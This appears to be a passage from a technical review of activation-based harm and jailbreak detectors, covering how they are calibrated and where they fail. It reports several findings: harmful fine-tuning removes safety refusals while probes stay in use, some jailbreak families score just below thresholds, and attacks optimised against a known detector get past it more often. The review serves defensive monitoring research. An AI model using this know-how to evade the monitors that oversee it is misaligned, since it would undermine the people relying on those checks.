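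With only 14 models, a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 42% to 92%. Half of the models were labeled "pass", so a scanner that passed everything would score 50%, which is inside that interval. Nine of the models are versions of Llama 3, so they are not independent tests. The sample does show that some modifications escape detection, since one counterexample is enough.

The separations are uncertain too, because each is estimated from 16 pairs. When Messenger resampled the pairs, 62% of the confidence intervals included the pass mark of 3.5. AMS also fits its direction to the same prompts it uses to measure the separation, which exaggerates the result. In a space with 100 equally noisy dimensions, two groups of 16 prompts from the *same* distribution would typically appear about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The effect is not always this large, since the base models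 score low, but it could differ between models, which makes a single threshold hard to justify. Measuring the separation on new pairs would remove this bias.

### A harm probe after harmful fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues asked whether a harm detector keeps working after an attack on the model's safety training. They first trained linear probes at four depths in each of six chat models, using 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, which cut refusals of harmful requests from over 90% to at most 6%. Finally, they applied the unchanged probes to the attacked models. With three training runs per model, this gave 72 results.

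The probes still ranked prompts well, with AUROCs from 0.750 to 0.995. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts scored about 0.84, and the probes beat it in 67 of the 72 cases. But at the original threshold, the probes were at most 60% accurate in 49 cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

A shift in the scores can lower a detector's accuracy without changing its AUROC. Suppose harmful prompts score between 1 and 3 and benign ones between −3 and −1, so a threshold of 0 separates them perfectly. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 4, harmful prompts still score higher than benign ones, so the AUROC is still 1, but the detector flags nothing. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell most where the average score had moved furthest, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

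In a related test on 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts, the old threshold classified only 33 or 34% of prompts correctly in several cases. A detector that flags nothing would score 33%, so in those cases nearly every harmful prompt went undetected.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar pattern after ordinary training. Probes from base models were about as accurate on instruction-tuned successors and on successors trained on another model's answers. The amount the safety direction had rotated poorly predicted whether a probe still worked. Thresholds needed recalibration on each new data set.

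### Recalibrating on benign prompts

A developer can reset the threshold without any harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues ran 100 benign prompts through each attacked model and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the prompts' scores. In the example above, benign prompts now score between −7 and −5, so the new threshold is just below −5 and again separates harmful prompts from benign ones.

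Real scores overlap more, and accuracy after recalibration ranged from 45 to 97% on four of the attacked models. The best test, on Llama-3.1-8B, used separate prompts for training, calibration and testing. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on harmful and benign prompts, rose from 0.602 to 0.713. The new threshold flagged 4 to 9% of benign prompts, so at 0.713 it caught only about half of the harmful ones.

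Recalibration can also make a detector worse. On a model fine-tuned only on benign data, it lowered balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 points. Before recalibrating, a developer should therefore check whether the scores of benign prompts have moved.

### Base models separate the same prompts

The ranking may survive fine-tuning because it depends little on safety training. Lee and colleagues trained new probes on three base models and their chat versions, using identical input. AUROCs were 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat models. Pretraining apparently provides most of the signal, and safety training adds a little. However, a high AUROC does not show that a model still refuses harmful requests.

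Lee and colleagues' results also conflict with Messenger's argument that the AMS scores are low because base models never learned to represent harmful and benign content in distinct regions. Both studies tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its AMS separation of 0.69 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.69 if the data were Gaussian, but Lee and colleagues' probes reached AUROCs of 0.915 to 0.944.

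The studies used different prompts, but the method probably matters too. AMS uses the difference of means, which can point along directions where prompts vary a lot for other reasons. A trained probe can give those directions less weight. If the method does matter, safety training makes an existing difference more prominent, and a low AMS score does not mean the difference is missing.

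## Thresholds, calibration and false alarms

The defender turns a score into a decision by choosing a threshold. Llorente-Saguer's 12-model study showed that a high AUROC does not guarantee good detection at a strict threshold. Fine-tuning can also make an old threshold useless. The defender therefore has to set the threshold from data, and the result depends heavily on the data used.

### The benign quantile rule

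The defender usually sets the threshold by scoring a calibration set of benign prompts that were not used to fit the detector. The defender picks an acceptable false-positive rate α and sets the threshold so that a fraction α of these prompts score above it. With 1,000 prompts and α = 0.01, ten prompts score above the threshold.

A slightly stricter version converts a new prompt's score s into a p-value, as Persist-3 does:

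p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the prompt if p ≤ α. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) sets out the guarantee that this rule's false-positive rate is at most α for any distribution of scores and any n, provided that new benign prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts, meaning that their order carries no information. With fewer than 99 calibration prompts, p cannot be as low as 0.01, so a detector with α = 0.01 flags nothing.

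That guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets, so the false-positive rate for a particular set can be higher. Suppose the threshold is the highest of n benign scores. The true false-positive rate exceeds 1% only if all n prompts came from the lower 99% of the benign distribution, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 is the minimum for 95% confidence in a 1% limit. Deng (2026) gives the same minimum for factory inspection in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, and calculates that the lowest limit 150 examples can support is 1.98%. A 5% limit needs 59 examples, and a 0.1% limit needs 2,995.

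The benign examples used to set a threshold must be independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) counts repeated attempts at one task as a single unit because they tend to get similar scores. In one test on AI agents, this left 23 benign units, too few to guarantee even a 10% limit on the false alarm rate, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

### Median and median absolute deviation

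The quantile rule relies on the few highest scores. A defender can instead estimate the centre and spread from the middle of the data and extrapolate:

threshold = median + c × 1.4826 × MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the scores from their median. For Gaussian data, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, so c = 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

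*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* shows how using the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) prevents masking, with five measurements as an example: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 63.1 and 6.28. The fourth has a misplaced decimal point, but it is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, so a typical cut-off of 2.5 would miss it. The median is 6.28 and the scaled MAD is 0.044, which puts the error more than 1,200 scaled MADs from the median.

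The median and the MAD tolerate contamination of nearly half the data, but the 99th percentile fails once more than 1% of the calibration scores are arbitrarily high.

The median rule assumes that benign scores follow a particular distribution. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) notes that the MAD scaling constant 1.4826 is correct only for normal data and that other distributions need a different constant. This matters for subspace detectors because many square the projection. If a benign projection is Gaussian with variance 1, its square has a median of 0.45 and a scaled MAD of 0.62. With c = 2.33, the rule sets the threshold at 1.90, and about 17% of benign prompts exceed it. Applying the rule before squaring, or using the quantile rule instead, avoids the problem.

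### When harmful prompts are rare

Suppose a service receives a million prompts and 0.1% of them are harmful. The detector catches 80% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of benign ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Of the 10,790 alarms, 800 (7.4%) are true. Catching every harmful prompt would raise this share to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while still detecting 80% of them would raise it to 44%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about attacks on computer systems and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance.

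Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate per check raises at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless tasks with ten independent checks. At 1% per check, the figure is still almost 10%.

A common way to handle false alarms is to use a detector that needs little compute to send flagged prompts to a second classifier instead of blocking them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a production system in which a linear probe on the model's activations sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system as a whole refused 0.05% of traffic, so fewer than one in 100 of the escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. A subspace score with a false-positive rate of several per cent can be useful as the first stage of such a system, even though it would block too many benign prompts if it were the only filter.

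### Harmful prompts in the calibration set

If a defender calibrates on live traffic, some of the supposedly benign prompts will be harmful. For example, with 10,000 calibration prompts and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, 100 scores lie above the threshold. We assume here that the harmful prompts score highest.

- **0.5% harmful:** All 50 harmful prompts lie above the threshold, so only 50 of the 9,950 benign ones do. The benign false-positive rate is about 0.5%, half the budget.
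- **2% harmful:** The 100 scores above the threshold all belong to harmful prompts, and the other 100 harmful prompts lie below it. The detector flags almost no benign prompts but misses half of the harmful ones, despite ranking every prompt correctly.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general bound. With n₀ benign and n₁ harmful calibration prompts, the benign false-positive rate is at most

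α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

where F is the average share of the harmful calibration prompts that score at or below the threshold. In the two cases above, F is 0 and 1/2, and the bound gives 0.5% and approximately zero.

The threshold therefore produces too few alarms as long as harmful prompts score high. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, 5% contamination lowered a nominal 5% false-positive rate to about 0.9%. If harmful prompts score low instead, the rate can slightly exceed the budget. With 200 harmful prompts at the very bottom of the ranking, it would be 100/9,800, or 1.02%.

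Deleting the highest scores can raise the false-positive rate if the defender overestimates the number of harmful prompts. If a defender expects 200 harmful prompts when there are only 50, deleting the top 200 also removes 150 benign prompts. The new threshold leaves 98 of the remaining 9,800 scores above it, so 248 of the 9,950 benign prompts exceed it in total, a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Bashari and colleagues recommend having people label the highest-scoring prompts and deleting only the harmful ones. In this example, 50 labels would be enough.

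The median rule needs no labels here. If 2% of prompts were harmful and benign scores were Gaussian, it would flag about 0.8% of benign prompts. It would also catch all the harmful prompts if they scored far enough above the benign ones.

None of this covers contamination in the data used to fit the subspace. Araz and Spannowsky point out that the guarantee no longer holds if the contamination affects the score itself. If a group of malicious prompts in that data rotates a principal component, every prompt's score changes. A clean calibration set can then restore the false-positive rate but not the detection rate.

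*The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) analyses a related risk in monitors that keep adjusting their threshold to hold the alarm rate at α. These monitors control false alarms even when the data change, but they also adjust to a slow harmful change, so the alarm rate stays at α and doesn't reveal it.

### From curated prompts to real users

Exchangeability fails most visibly when the calibration prompts come from a tidy public data set. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (November 2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured the effect on four detectors that use a model's internal signals:

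- MTK, the method from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, which compares a prompt with benign and malicious reference examples in each layer
- GradSafe, which compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of safe and unsafe examples
- HiddenDetect, which analyses hidden states for signs of refusal
- a linear probe trained on MTK's 800 benign and 800 malicious reference examples

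They tested these on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B with twelve families of jailbreak, including translations, persuasive rewrites and added suffixes. They first set each threshold for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to 5% on new Dolly prompts, but was 12 to 27%, depending on the model, on benign prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users.

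The linear probe is closest to the harm directions that other researchers fit from labelled prompts. The table shows its results, with detection averaged over the twelve families.

| Model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | False positives on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold (5%) | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold (5%) | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold (1%) |
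|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

Much of the probe's apparent success with the Dolly threshold came from exceeding the allowed false-positive rate. Vicuna's rate of 16.4% would mean about 164,000 false alarms in the example with a million prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on separate ToxicChat prompts, the false-positive rate returned to roughly 5% and detection fell by 20 to 36 points. With an allowed false-positive rate of 1%, the highest average detection rate that any of the four internal detectors reached on any model was 41.6%, on Llama-3, although the probe's AUROC there was 0.938.

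The small size of the calibration set does not explain the gap. Chance alone could push the false-positive rate to about 9%, but most cases were above that, and 200 ToxicChat prompts gave a better threshold than 200 Dolly prompts. One likely cause is that MTK's reference examples and the probe's training data both include 300 other Dolly prompts, so both detectors had learned what Dolly prompts look like and gave new ones unusually low scores. Calibration prompts should therefore not overlap with the reference data or come from the same source.

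Thresholds calibrated on WildChat, another collection of real conversations, worked better on ToxicChat than those calibrated on Dolly, though not perfectly. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calibrating on WildChat for a 0.1% refusal rate overestimated refusals in production, where three earlier versions of the system refused 0.036 to 0.073% of traffic.

### Different kinds of benign prompt

Benign traffic mixes different kinds of prompts, and a single threshold can give them very different false-alarm rates. Suppose 90% of benign prompts are ordinary chat and 10% concern computer code, which scores higher. A threshold set on the pooled prompts could flag 0.1% of chat prompts and 9.1% of code prompts, for an overall rate of exactly 1%. The detector would meet a 1% false-alarm budget, but programmers would find the service unusable.

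In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) found a much larger imbalance across 15 chat models. They set a linear probe's threshold using harmless instructions that contained alarming words, such as a request for synonyms for "murder" to use in an essay. The probe then flagged 59% of harmless requests inside jailbreak-style wrappers, while the models refused about 4%. The probe's training data included many alarming but harmless prompts, which probably lowered the scores of such prompts and therefore the threshold, as happened with Dolly.

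With a threshold set on both kinds of prompt together, the probe caught 31.5% of harmful requests that had been reworded or wrapped. At the same false-positive rate, the models' own refusals caught 32.1% and a text-only classifier caught 32.7%. Latent Guard reached 44% at the last token of the chat template, but its score there mostly tracked refusal. Harm directions look less effective when methods are compared at equal false-positive rates, because a method then gets no credit for simply flagging more prompts.

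Defenders can measure false positives separately for each group of inputs. Kramár and colleagues measured them for prompts that tend to trigger false alarms, benign prompts that resemble attacks, multi-turn conversations and random long inputs. Araz and Spannowsky describe a version of the quantile rule that sets a separate threshold for each group. The guarantee then holds within every group, provided the defender chooses the groups before looking at the scores, but each group needs its own 299 prompts for a 1% limit.

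A change of task, like fine-tuning, can make a detector's threshold unreliable even when its scores still rank inputs well. *SpecGuard* (2026), which describes a backdoor detector, reports that benign scores differed between chat, maths, code and summarisation, but that AUROC was still 0.874 for summarisation, the hardest case. It recommends recalibrating on representative traffic.

### Attack families that fall just below the threshold

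Recalibration cannot help when a whole family of attacks scores slightly too low. On Llama-3, MTK separated SAA attacks from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.918, but caught only 0.2% of them at a 5% false-positive rate. These figures are compatible because the SAA prompts have very similar scores. If every prompt in a family scores higher than 92% of benign prompts, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold at the 95th percentile of benign scores catches none of them.

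Small changes to the allowed false-positive rate can greatly change how many attacks are caught. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a measured false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Gao reports a similar failure in a test on agents. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 tasks that contained an unsafe attempt.

In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one sizeable attack family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% budget. An average over families hides this gap, and so does an average over attacks if one family dominates the test set.

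Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text looks, caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models at a 1% false-alarm budget, while the internal detectors caught at most 0.2%. It did badly on fluent attacks, so it would work best alongside a detector that uses activations. All of these results are for published attacks, and a known detector catches fewer attacks that are deliberately optimised against it.

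### The reference examples are part of the detector

Tehabsim and colleagues also replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples that MTK uses for comparison, either with ordinary harmful prompts or with SAA-style prompts, and then recalibrated the threshold at 5%. None of the new examples appeared in the test set.

| Model | SAA caught, ordinary examples | SAA caught, SAA-style examples | Other families caught, ordinary examples | Other families caught, SAA-style examples |
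|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new examples raised detection of SAA from almost nothing to 100% but lowered average detection of the other eleven families by six or seven percentage points. On Mistral, they made all the results worse.

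MTK's scoring formula helps explain the trade-off. In each layer, MTK sorts the reference examples by distance from the prompt and averages the ranks of the nearest benign ones. If the order is benign, malicious, malicious, benign, the benign ranks are 1 and 4, which average 2.5. Two new malicious examples at the front of the list push those ranks to 3 and 6, and the average to 4.5. MTK flags prompts whose averages follow an unusual pattern across layers, so reference examples that resemble SAA can make SAA prompts stand out. These examples also replace ones that may have been close to other attacks, and they change the averages of benign prompts, which moves the threshold.

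Even a random redraw of the examples can change the results. On Mistral, with the test prompts fixed, SAA detection ranged from 0 to 100% across draws. The random seeds in MTK's published code ranked first or second out of about 50 by average AUROC, so a typical draw would do worse than the published configuration. On Llama-2, three badly formatted entries among the malicious examples affected how well MTK ranked SAA prompts.

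A fitted subspace has the same dependence, although it stores no examples. Suppose benign activations have variance 1 in every direction, attack family A shifts them by 4 along x, and family B shifts them by 4 along y. The defender projects onto the difference of means and sets the threshold to give 1% false positives.

| Harmful reference prompts | Direction | A caught | B caught |
|---|---|---|---|
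| Half A, half B | (0.71, 0.71) | 69% | 69% |
| 90% A, 10% B | (0.99, 0.11) | 95% | 3% |

Neither family has changed, and both detectors have the same false-positive rate. Using both directions and scoring by squared length would catch about 87% of each family. That is a better compromise, but the detection rate for A still falls by eight percentage points because noise along the second direction raises the threshold. The defender also needs enough examples of B to find the second direction.

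The benign reference prompts determine the mean that a detector subtracts, the covariance it uses for whitening, and the subspace from which it measures residuals. Replacing either the benign or the harmful prompts therefore produces a different detector. The old threshold and the old detection rates for each attack family no longer apply, even if the overall AUROC barely changes.
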